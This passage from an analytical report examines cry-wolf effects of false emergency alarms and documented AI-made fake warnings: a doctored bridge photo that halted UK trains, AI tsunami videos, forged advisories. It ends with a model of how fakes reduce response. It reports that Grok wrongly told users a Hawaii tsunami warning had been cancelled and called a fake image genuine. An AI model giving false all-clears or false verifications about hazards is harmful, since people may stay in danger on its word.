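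| Dow and Cutter | Two unnecessary evacuations | Evacuation | None clear |
| Simmons and Sutter (2009) | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | Large rise in casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | Stated intention | Fall, through lower trust |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported behaviour | Fall |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported behaviour | None |
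| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Protective action | None |

Perceived and actual false alarms are almost unrelated. In Trainor's interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale where 1 meant "never", although in most of the areas more than half the warnings had been false. Lim and colleagues also found that people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed. One explanation is that the weather service does not tell people afterwards that a warning was false. A family that spent twenty minutes in the basement while hail hit the roof has no reason to think the warning was a mistake, and may never find out whether a tornado touched down. The timing of Trainor's calls may also have lowered the ratings, since most of the people had just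 had a real tornado in their area.

A study of perceived errors is therefore largely a study of attitudes, and can't show what would happen if forecasters issued fewer false alarms. But Trainor's result implies that the false-alarm ratio changes people's behaviour, and it is hard to see how it could if they don't notice it. They might learn from experience without keeping count, as people learn which of their colleagues tend to exaggerate. Or the ratio might be correlated with something else about the county that affects behaviour.

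**People also disagree about what a false alarm is.** Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define the term. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them mentioned lies. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. These distinctions don't appear in the official statistics, where a warning counts as a hit even if the tornado crosses an empty field ten miles away.

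In 2007 Barnes and colleagues proposed a continuum to replace the division of warnings into hits and false alarms. Trainor and colleagues explain that it is meant to separate real mistakes from predictions that failed because the weather was uncertain. If people forgive those failed predictions, a high official false-alarm ratio may do little damage in a region where most false alarms are close calls. LeClerc cites a study of warning systems for drivers that supports this idea, in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause.

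**Trust predicts intentions better than behaviour.** In Ripberger's survey, people who trusted the weather service more were more likely to say they would act. In Trainor's interviews, trust in local weather providers had no statistically significant link with what people had done. Other factors mattered more. People without a household emergency plan were much less likely to have acted, and in Trainor's model this difference was as large as the one associated with a 38-point difference in the false alarm ratio. People without children at home were also less likely to have acted.

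Regional differences may be the most important reason studies disagree about the effect of actual false alarm ratios. These ratios vary from place to place along with income, housing, tornado risk and people's attitude to risk. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues chose an experiment partly because it is difficult to separate these factors in observational studies. Simmons and Sutter compared places across the whole country, Trainor's team compared places from New York to Colorado, and both found an effect. Lim and colleagues found none within one region, where counties have more in common. This pattern is what one would expect if regional differences had produced the earlier results. But counties in one region may also have similar false alarm ratios, and a small effect is hard to detect when the ratio varies little.

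### How large the effect is likely to be, and for whom

For weather warnings, the cry-wolf effect on an average person is probably small. The experiments are the best evidence that it exists, because researchers assigned the false alarms at random. When Hembach-Stunden and colleagues doubled the share of false warnings, people offered only 8% less for protection. For real storms, a reasonable estimate is that ten more false alarms per hundred warnings would reduce the number of people who act by between zero, as in Lim's surveys, and about four in every hundred, as in Trainor's interviews. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because differences between counties could explain much of Trainor's result.

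A single extra false alarm would have an even smaller effect. Suppose a county had ten tornado warnings in three years and seven were false. One more false alarm would raise the false alarm ratio from 70% to 73%. By Trainor's estimate, the number of people who act on the next warning would fall from 70 in 100 to 69.

A small change in behaviour can produce the much larger effect seen in the casualty figures. Suppose 1,000 people are in the path of a tornado, which kills one in 100 of those without shelter and one in 1,000 of those in a shelter. These risks are invented for illustration. If 70% take shelter, the expected number of deaths is 3.7. If only 65% do, it is 4.15, an increase of 12%, which is the bottom of the range that Simmons and Sutter estimated. The top of their range, a 29% increase, would require the share who take shelter to fall to about 58%. When most people already respond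 to warnings, deaths are concentrated among the minority who don't, so even a drop in response too small for a survey to detect could cause a substantial increase in deaths.

Averages may also hide effects that cancel out. Nautilus quotes Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, who says false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others hypervigilant. After Hawaii's mistaken missile alert in 2018, at least one person told her team he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others planned to be better prepared next time.

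The effect is likely to be strongest where the same system repeatedly gives false alarms, without a reason people can accept, and they have never seen it give a correct warning. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam that the city of Seattle operates. In July 2020 a crew working on the warning system set it off by accident, and the loudspeakers announced that the dam had failed. People fled, and traffic blocked the roads. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody else came. One resident, who had expected to die on the first day, said "I just don't trust it anymore" and that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

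Carnation is only one town, and nobody has systematically measured how people there responded. But it differs from tornado country in ways the research suggests are important. A tornado warning usually comes with a dark sky, and most people in the region know of a real tornado. In Carnation there was no storm to explain the siren, and the dam has never failed. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the four tornado surveys, similarly told Nautilus that how people respond to a familiar hazard may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a warning about an unprecedented dam breach.

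People who already distrust the sender are the most likely to dismiss a warning, if Ripberger's results carry over to behaviour. Trainor and colleagues found that age, sex and race did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, or whether they acted, after accounting for other factors. People who have no emergency plan need more attention because fewer of them act to begin with, so even a slight drop in response leaves a larger number of them exposed.

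All the false alarms in these studies came from honest forecasts, faulty equipment or an experimenter's computer, so the studies don't show whether deliberate fakes have the same effect.

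## What AI-made false alarms have done so far

Reporters and fact-checkers have documented many synthetic false alarms since 2023. Very few demonstrably led anyone to act, other than the agencies that issued denials. The clearest case of one that did is a picture of a broken bridge that stopped trains in northern England for an hour and a half.

| Route | Case | AI use | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
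| Fabricated evidence | Damaged bridge, Lancaster, December 2025 | Suspected | Operator closed the line; 32 services delayed |
| Fabricated evidence | Tsunami videos, July 2025 | Proven for many clips | None known |
| Fabricated evidence | Wildfire pictures, British Columbia, August 2025 | Almost certain | Fire service issued a warning |
| Imitation alert | Storm warnings for US states, September 2026 | Found in many posts | None known |
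| Imitation alert | Mississippi governor's advisory, 2026 | Asserted by the state | State issued a warning |
| Imitation alert | "Nuclear alert" audio, May 2025 | Unconfirmed, like the audio itself | None known |
| Wrong AI output | Grok's tsunami all-clear, July 2025 | Certain | None known |
| Wrong AI output | Hurricane graphic, Alabama, October 2026 | Reported second-hand | A meteorologist noticed |

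None of these fakes came through an official channel, and the intruders who hijacked US radio stations in 2025 played a song, not a synthetic voice. The closest case to an AI channel intrusion happened in 2023, when hackers broadcast a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin in Russian border regions. Beaty lists it among his examples of AI misinformation.

### Fabricated evidence

**Carlisle Bridge.** A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District on the night of 3 December 2025. It caused no reported damage, but social media users soon spread a picture that seemed to show a railway bridge in Lancaster partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025).

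The bridge stayed closed for about an hour and a half, and 32 passenger and freight services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. The closure happened in the middle of the night, but Futurism notes that it affected trains up and down the line. Network Rail complained of an unnecessary delay "at a cost to the taxpayer" but did not give a figure.

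It is less certain that AI made the picture. The suspicion rests largely on a chatbot's analysis. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which identified places that someone might have altered. Chatbots are unreliable at judging pictures, and even a correct answer would show only that someone had edited this one, which people could do long before generative AI existed. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's precise origin was still unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. Other outlets left out this uncertainty. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) states as fact that a prankster used AI, and its caption gets the name of the bridge wrong.

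If AI did make the picture, it helped the hoaxer by making it quickly. The hoaxer needed a picture of damage to one particular bridge on the night of the earthquake, so an old photograph would not have worked. Someone skilled with editing software could have made the picture, but far fewer people could have done so in time.

A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had a similar effect in May 2023. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that it was shared thousands of times and that Dow futures (contracts that track expected US stock prices) dropped briefly before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. Both fakes worked on professionals who have to act quickly on little evidence. A trader who waits for confirmation may sell too late, and a rail operator has good reason to stop trains from crossing a bridge that may have collapsed. Residents deciding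 whether to leave home usually want more evidence, so neither case is a good guide to how they would respond.

The fake tsunami videos that followed the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025 spread much further. Digital Watch's *AI-generated video misleads as tsunami footage in Japan* describes one video of large waves approaching the Japanese coast that drew over 39 million views. The highest wave to reach Japan measured 1.3 metres. Elmas (2025), in *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*, examined a compilation posted from Papua New Guinea, which had more than 11 million views and 7,200 shares. When people asked where the scenes were, the poster answered "Japan".

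Checkers could trace the clips, so AI use is well established here. Two clips in the compilation carried the watermark of a TikTok account that often posts AI-generated weather videos, and in another a house changed colour. The text on the video gave the date as 23 July, about a week before the earthquake. Fact-checkers at AAP, an Australian news agency, had already exposed one of the clips when people passed it off as flooding in Texas. The British charity Full Fact checked a different compilation of ten clips, supposedly from Russia, in *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025). At least four were known AI fakes that people had shared before the earthquake, and the rest were probably AI-generated too.

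Much of the AI footage was itself old. People recycled AI clips just as they recycle real ones, so fact-checkers could identify them by finding earlier copies. One worry about generated video is that there will be no earlier copy to find.

Real footage with false captions spread about as widely, so misleading tsunami videos would have been easy to find even without AI. Elmas (2025), in *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake*, found that a 2017 clip of high waves in Durban, South Africa, had more than 15 million views as supposed tsunami footage. Other posts used a 2023 storm in Turkey, a 2017 landslide in Greenland and beluga whales stranded two years earlier.

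No one is known to have evacuated, or stayed put, because of one of these videos. The view counts are a poor measure of risk. They are worldwide totals, and Elmas published the 11 million figure one week after the earthquake, long after the warnings had ended. A more useful figure would be the number of people in a warned area who saw a fake while the warning was in force.

On 5 August 2025, British Columbia's wildfire service published two aerial pictures of aircraft over burning forest and warned that both were fake. CKPGToday's *BC Wildfire Service warns AI photos spread misinformation and uncertainty* (2025) reports that one came from a self-described "digital creator", who had posted it on Facebook on 31 July with a caption about the Drought Hill fire near Peachland. That fire had been out of control on 30 July, but its status had improved significantly several hours before the post,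 according to rdnewsNOW's *Phoney wildfire images cause confusion on social media* (2025). Anyone who believed the picture would have thought the danger was growing, although it had already eased.

The account's profile said it shared "AI art", and the pictures had errors typical of AI images. One showed the numbers of highways 97 and 97C painted on the road, as if on an online map. A photojournalist who covers wildfires thought one of the aircraft was not a real helicopter. The account added a disclaimer to one post after commenters noticed, but left the other unchanged.

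York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* infers from the comments that some viewers had not realised the pictures were fake. Comments are weak evidence of what viewers believed, and weaker evidence of what they did. The fire service feared that the pictures could affect evacuation decisions, which was reasonable given the timing. Global News' *BC Wildfire Service warns of sharing AI-generated images of fires* (2025) reports that 387 homes were under an evacuation order that day, although the order was for a fire on Vancouver Island, not the one near Peachland.

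The service and members of the public found more fakes that summer, some of which made fires look smaller than they were, according to PetaPixel's *Wildfire Service Condems AI Images Spreading on Social Media* (2025). Those images deserve more attention than they got, because they may persuade a family to stay, whereas an exaggerated fire may send someone away a day early.

### Imitation alerts

**Storm warnings by state.** In September 2026 the US fact-checking site Lead Stories reported on a stream of Facebook posts that each warned one state of a dangerous storm. *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) found that many of them were AI-generated. The posts follow a template in which a map shows the state under a bright weather radar image, with its main cities marked, and the caption lists flash floods, fallen trees and power cuts. The state, cities and hashtags change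 from post to post. One post showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, which has no sea coast, and another called a storm in Texas the "Texas Express".

The posts never include the storm's arrival time, so readers don't know how soon they would need to act. But leaving it out makes sense for someone who wants clicks, because the post looks urgent whenever Facebook shows it.

Lead Stories calls the posts viral, but there is no count of how many people believed them. A single post probably does little damage, since it advises people to charge devices, avoid flooded roads and check local weather updates, which will show that there is no storm. Repetition is more worrying, because someone who sees such a post every few days will see far more false alarms from Facebook than from the weather service, and may not remember which came from which. It is not known whether people confuse the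 two in this way.

*Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2 December 2026) reports that the state's Department of Public Safety disowned a document falsely attributed to the governor and called it AI-generated. The department's statement is the main evidence that AI was involved. According to Bureau of AI, the forgery announced statewide limits on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events.

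The forged document barely counts as a false alarm, because it announced restrictions on people's weekends rather than telling them to flee a danger. But the same seals and signature could have been used on a fake evacuation order. The document also carried a QR code, which the department told people not to scan. The code suggests that the forger may have been after money or passwords, and made the document look official so that people would scan it. There are no known victims, and it is unclear how many people saw the document.

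**The "nuclear alert" recording.** The most alarming case on the list may never have happened as described. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May. In *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, the doctoral candidate Adan Mirza mentions fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. He claims that such material caused panic across the region, but doesn't name the commander or a source for the recording. Beaty repeated the claim two months later without adding detail.

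ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed false claims about the conflict posted on X from 6 to 11 May. In *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), ISD says that perhaps the most influential AI fake was a doctored video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The most popular copy had about 825,000 views. ISD does not mention a nuclear alert. The recording may have spread in private chats, which a study of X would miss, but it should count as unconfirmed until someone produces a copy or a first-hand account.

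The same conflict produced a well-documented imitation alert. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, report that around midnight on 12 May several Indian accounts posted nearly identical claims of a radiation leak in Pakistan. They illustrated the claims with hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one account added a forged government letter confirming the leak. A spokesman for the Pakistani ministry denied that the letter was real, according to Geo Fact Check's *Fake document claims radiation leak in Pakistan after India conflict*. The letter gave the time of the accident as "approximately 24:55 hours", which is not a valid time. Residents would still have had trouble checking such a letter themselves. Khan and colleagues do not list it among the AI-generated material, and it was apparently made without AI.

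AI fakes reached large audiences during the fighting. An AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins drew 9.6 million views on X. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later warned that AI-enabled disinformation could have prolonged the war and possibly led to a nuclear confrontation. That is a judgement about what might have happened. A decision that a commander or minister made because of a fake would be evidence of harm.

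### Wrong AI output passed on in good faith

Grok's mistake during the Hawaii tsunami warning was the reverse of a false alarm, since it told people that a real danger had passed. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a reprint of a report from San Francisco, Grok wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. after data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. But the centre had issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

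Some users had similar complaints about the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. At least one of these users had forced the summary to appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so it is unclear how many ordinary searchers saw the same thing. Google said its search results update quickly as new information appears.

It is not known whether anyone stayed in the evacuation zone because of Grok. Anyone who did was lucky that the waves caused no major damage. A false all-clear is still potentially the most dangerous error in the table, because it reaches people just after they have received a genuine warning, when they are looking for confirmation, and gives them a clear answer that most of them would like to hear.

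Grok has made similar mistakes when people used it to check pictures. After a knife attack on a train at Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, it said an AI-generated image of an injured man appeared genuine, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). Google Lens, an image search tool, attributed the same image to a BBC report. ISD found that X users often asked Grok about claims from the India–Pakistan fighting, and that it sometimes verified them only days later. These findings cover Grok's public replies in 2025. Newer models may do better, but their answers will still be limited by how current the pages they find are.

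In the Alabama case, the county emergency manager spread the error himself with the chatbot graphic. He wanted local people to focus on the risk from a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, and the chatbot produced what he asked for. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle the story second-hand, having heard it from a meteorologist. The county is unnamed, and there is no record of whether the graphic did any harm. By exaggerating the wind after a Category 3 hurricane, it may have made some residents more careful. It may also have led a few to distrust the next graphic from that office, and they would have had better reason to do so than people who had only seen a fake on Facebook.

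### Rumours around the national alert test

On 17 November 2026 the US government tested the Emergency Alert System on radio and television across the country. It had announced the test in September, and federal rules require one at least every three years. But the test came days after a Microsoft outage and a brief halt to all US flights, and some people on social media took the three events together as signs of a coming catastrophe. TikTok videos predicted a 90-day blackout that would start on the day of the test.

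One widely shared video used altered news conference footage to make President Trump appear to announce the blackout. Watford, who reports the case, does not say whether the footage was altered with AI. The account behind the video also encouraged people to buy cryptocurrency before the supposed emergency. FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here", and the vice president and the homeland security secretary told Americans that they did not need to stockpile supplies.

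The spread of these videos does not prove that the public no longer believes in alert tests. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski cautions against inferring belief from viral posts, and adds that most conspiracy theories fade as the news moves on. People share such videos because they find them funny or infuriating, as well as because they believe them. Sales of bottled water and generators in the week before 17 November would be better evidence of belief than view counts, as would a survey of what people did when the test interrupted their programme.

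Officials spent time denying the rumours. The episode also shows that an alerting authority can contribute to a rumour without making any mistake. The test was routine and the authorities had given two months' notice, but people still treated it as an omen.

### Which harms are documented

The documented harms are small: an hour and a half without trains on one line, a momentary dip in share futures, and the time public bodies spent on denials and warnings. In none of these cases is an AI-made fake known to have caused a death, injury or evacuation. Fakes could also make people flee needlessly, leave too late or lose trust in warnings, or could escalate a conflict to war, but these are still only fears.

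The lack of any known case in which an AI fake emptied a town is fairly good evidence that large, sudden evacuations have been rare or absent so far, because local reporters would have noticed one and the fake would have become famous. It is very weak evidence about whether fakes have made people slower to act on real warnings. If a woman in a flood zone spends ten extra minutes checking a warning because she has seen three fake ones that month, no one records the delay the way Network Rail records late trains. Fakes could therefore have already slowed thousands of people down without any press report showing it.

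The record also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from AI and how much from rumour in general. False claims have spread widely without AI. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) recounts that after the 2023 wildfires on Maui, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon, and others alleged that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. A one-sentence rumour like the FEMA claim can put people off applying. Khan and colleagues found that recycled footage was the most common kind of falsehood on both sides of the India–Pakistan conflict. AI seems to matter most when a fake has to be specific and made quickly, as in Lancaster, or when one person wants to produce fifty versions, as with the storm posts.

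### How the cases were selected

The synthetic false alarms that fact-checkers and reporters have covered are not a representative sample. Fact-checkers tend to pick already popular posts that they can disprove. This favours videos on public platforms over voice messages in family group chats, and it makes the typical fake look more successful than it is. A fake that twelve people saw and ignored gets no article, and neither does one that a small town believed for an hour if nobody told a journalist.

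*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, all of which raised the possibility that AI had played a part. The fact-checkers were unequivocal that it had in only 33 of them and called it almost certain in another 13. In the other 66, they considered it "very likely" at most. Counting every article that mentions AI as an AI case would therefore include many unproven ones.

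The same researchers concluded that 66 of the 112 claims had little or no potential for serious consequences. The most common reason, in 24 cases, was that too few people believed the claim. In 19 the topic was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only slightly inaccurate. The other 46 had the potential to cause or contribute to harm, but did not necessarily do so. Politics came up in 71 of the checks. The study identified eight kinds of harm, none of which was a weaker response to emergency warnings. That may mean this harm is rare, or that researchers have seldom looked for it.

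Reporters favour cases with a dramatic picture and an official who will comment. The Carlisle Bridge hoax had both, and its coverage shows how one uncertain case can look like many pieces of evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and labels them automatically. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* lists eleven articles about the bridge. Nearly all are labelled as reports of an AI-made picture, and in only one label is AI's role described as suspected. The BBC's original report is instead labelled as involving AI because a chatbot helped to examine the picture, while a Yahoo article with the same headline is labelled as reporting a picture made by AI. Someone who counted articles would find eleven AI incidents, although there was only one hoax and neither the person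 responsible nor the tool they used is known.

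## Estimating the effect of fakes on the next real warning

Apparently nobody has measured how people who have seen AI-made fakes respond to the next real warning. An estimate has to start from related research, mainly on false alarms issued in good faith, and those findings may not apply to fakes.

### Honest false alarms and deliberate fakes

When a tornado warning is followed by no tornado, people learn something about the forecaster's skill, but a forged warning shows only that someone else can imitate the forecaster's messages. A resident who sees the difference can blame the forger and trust the forecaster as much as before. Research on honest false alarms gives this view some support, because people seem to forgive a false alarm more easily when they can see its cause, and forgery is an easy cause to understand.

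Other people may come to doubt anything that looks official, as Beaty expects. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the readiness to dismiss real evidence as fake. On this view, a resident can think highly of the weather service and still wait to act on a warning because she isn't sure the service sent it.

Both views depend on people finding out about the forgery, and many won't. Beaty cites research suggesting that engagement with a viral post can halve in under two hours, which is faster than most fact-checkers work. Someone who saw the fake and missed the correction will remember the fake as the county's mistake, so the findings on honest false alarms should apply in full to that person. After a channel intrusion, people may also blame both the intruder for the lie and the authority for leaving its equipment unsecured.

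Earthquake phone alerts are a useful comparison because people can tell within seconds whether the danger is real. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) covers a 2025 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, Turkey. Among people who received an alert and felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less, while 1,022 said it made no difference. People who felt even weak shaking were less likely to lose trust, apparently because the shaking confirmed the alert. Most people who lost trust had received the alert after the shaking, too late to be useful. A fake evacuation notice provides neither confirmation nor useful time, so it should reduce trust more than a warning of a weak earthquake does, at least among people who think the notice was genuine.

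The two views make different predictions, which researchers could test:

| What to observe after a fake | If people blame the forger | If people doubt whatever looks official |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the next real warning, once the authority has exposed the fake | Back to normal | Lower or slower |
| Response on channels that nobody has forged | Unchanged | Also lower or slower |
| Opinion of the authority's forecasts | Unchanged | Unchanged, but more doubt about who sent a message |
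| People who hear "it was forged", compared with people who hear "we made a mistake" | Respond more readily | Respond no more readily, and perhaps less |

A game like the road-salting experiment would be a cheap way to start. The experimenter would give every player the same false alarms, tell half of them that a forecaster had erred and the other half that someone had forged the message, and then time their responses to a real warning. After an actual hoax, researchers could compare how people responded to the next real warning in the town the hoax reached and in a similar town it missed. The comparison would have to include how long people took to respond.

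### Alerts that people know AI wrote

Some genuine alerts now involve chatbots too. According to Bittle, emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information the public needs, and public communication is one of the uses of AI that interests them most. If people start to treat any sign of AI as a sign of forgery, some will disbelieve accurate alerts from authorities that use chatbots.

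Research on AI labels suggests that the sender's reputation would suffer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. People who already liked AI reacted less strongly. In another study it reviews, readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its creator was less qualified.

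It is less clear that a label changes what people do with the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read arguments about US policy proposals. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some that a human had, and some were told nothing. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. This fits with the other findings if people can think less of a sender and still accept the message. But people can judge a policy argument on its merits, whereas with a flood warning they have to take someone's word for a danger they often can't see.

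There is less research on emergency messages themselves. Researchers at the University of Texas ran AI-written and human-written preparedness advertisements on Facebook in February 2025. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025), the AI-written advertisements caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. The university gives no sample sizes, and it is unclear whether readers knew which advertisements were AI-written. If they didn't, the result reflects writing style rather than trust in AI.

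A team at Hong Kong Baptist University designed an experiment that comes closer to the question. They planned to show 420 people a simulated social media feed with a hurricane alert, an evacuation order and the location of a shelter. Half would see an AI named as the source and half a human. Within each half, some would get the right shelter address and others a wrong one that local people could easily recognise. The researchers expected an AI's mistake to reduce trust and willingness to comply more than a human's. Their July 2025 conference abstract reports no results, so it is not yet evidence for or against that prediction.

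A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, gives some reason to doubt the prediction. Participants watched an AI robot lose its way and admit its mistakes, then decided whether to follow it through a burning building. Nearly three in five followed it, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). People under pressure may rely on the guidance in front of them even after they have seen it fail. However, the participants were in no real danger, and a robot walking ahead of someone is harder to ignore than a text message.

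### Whether fakes lower belief in true messages

Misinformation researchers have done the most relevant experiments, although nearly all used news headlines. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, showed 2,735 Americans a mixture of true and false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. The share of false headlines ranged from 17% to 83% across groups. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. They did not rate the headlines as less accurate and were no better or worse at telling true from false, but they became more confident that they could.

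This is mildly reassuring because participants seem to have judged each headline by its content and not by how many fakes surrounded it. If people treat warnings the same way, a large number of fakes would lower their opinion of warnings in general but have much less effect on whether they believe the particular warning they receive.

Warning people about fakes may do more damage than the fakes. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) showed 897 Canadian adults explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce either political disinformation or art. The videos about generative AI made viewers more likely to call online news false. Signal detection analysis, which measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a general readiness to answer "false", showed that only the readiness had changed. In an invented example, a viewer who used to reject 60 of 100 false stories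 and 40 of 100 true ones might now reject 70 and 50. She would catch ten more fakes but also reject ten more true stories, which is a bad trade when a true story is a tsunami warning.

Short warnings lowered trust in accurate information in some experiments and had no effect in others. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review, describes a study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misinformation lowered belief in both true and false headlines, and one by Greene and Murphy in which such warnings had no effect on the harms they were meant to prevent. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) tested banners like those Google puts above search results. A banner about unreliable sources reduced trust in the accurate results but not in the misinformation, perhaps because participants already distrusted it. A banner saying that results were changing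 quickly, which is closer to what a reader would see in an emergency, made no difference.

These effects may not last. In a US experiment, several of the fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news stories about misinformation made people more sceptical of true claims, but the scepticism had disappeared a week later. Most people go much longer than that between emergency warnings. A campaign about fakes would be more dangerous during an emergency, when an authority tells people to distrust what they see and then needs them to believe an evacuation order an hour later.

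Only one of these studies followed people's behaviour outside the survey. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, whose readers took one of two picture quizzes in early 2025. One quiz asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated, and the other asked which countries the pictures came from. In total, 17,199 readers took part. Those who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, hardly better than guessing among four options. They became more worried about misinformation and trusted every outlet a little less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The fall in trust was small, at about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 in the team's 2025 working paper.

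Yet the same readers' visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes reduce people's trust in every source but reduce it least for trustworthy ones, which makes those sources more valuable.

An alerting authority could hope that residents who have been fooled once will likewise turn to its website first. But more than nine in ten participants were subscribers, and only the heavy readers visited more often. People who seldom look at the county's website may not start because of a fake. Visiting a newspaper is also a way of checking the news, and if people respond to fakes by checking the official source more often, that protects them from the next fake but delays their response to the next real warning.

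### A model of who acts

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for fakes to do serious harm. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, such as a lost day's pay, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the danger came. Let *p* be the chance that a message is genuine and *q* the chance that a genuine warning comes true. Someone who acts pays *C* every time. Someone who ignores the message loses *L* only if it is genuine and also comes true, which has a chance of *p* × *q*. Acting is therefore worthwhile if

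*p* × *q* > *C*/*L*

The players in the road-salting game faced the same choice, with *C*/*L* at 0.2.

Suppose that *q* is 0.26, roughly the share of US tornado warnings that come true, and that people's *C*/*L* values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A woman with a basement under her kitchen would be near 0, and a man who would have to close his shop and carry his father down four floors would be near 0.5. With no fakes, *p* is 1, and everyone whose *C*/*L* is below 0.26 acts, which is 0.26 ÷ 0.5, or 52% of people.

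If there is one fake for every 20 genuine messages and nobody can tell them apart, the chance that a message is genuine falls to 20/21, or 0.952, and *p* × *q* falls to 0.248. The share who act falls to 49.5%, or about 2,500 fewer people in a city of 100,000. With one fake for every genuine message, *p* is 0.5 and only 26% act.

In this model a fake and an honest false alarm have the same effect, because each lowers the chance that the next message is followed by danger. That makes it possible to compare the model with field data. If the false alarm ratio rose by ten percentage points, *q* would fall from 0.26 to 0.16 and the share who act from 52% to 32%. The link that Trainor and colleagues found between false alarm ratios and behaviour implies a fall to about 47%, and Lim and colleagues found no fall at all. The model therefore exaggerates the effect at least fourfold. The last column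 of this table treats each fake as an honest false alarm and applies Trainor's figure instead:

| Fakes per 20 genuine messages | *p* | Share who act in the model | Fewer people acting, per 100,000 | The same, using Trainor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 49.5% | 2,500 | 600 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 41.6% | 10,400 | 2,600 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 26% | 26,000 | 6,400 |

For one fake in 20, a reasonable range is from zero to about 600 fewer people per 100,000. The lower half of that range is more likely, for the same reason as with honest false alarms. The estimate in the bottom row is much less certain, because nobody has studied a place where half of all emergency messages were fake.

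The results also depend on how accurate the real warnings are. If *q* were 0.8, everyone in the model would keep acting until there were more than six fakes for every ten genuine messages. When warnings usually come true, people can have considerable doubt about the sender and still have reason to act. Tornado warnings are less accurate, so a little doubt can be enough to stop people from acting. Fakes should therefore do the most harm to the least certain warnings.

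The even spread of *C*/*L* is a guess. A single fake in 20 would change nothing if nobody had a value just under 0.26, but if many people did, it could lead most of them to stay put. A survey could replace the guess by asking people what they would have to give up to act on a warning.

### Vivid fakes and uneven exposure

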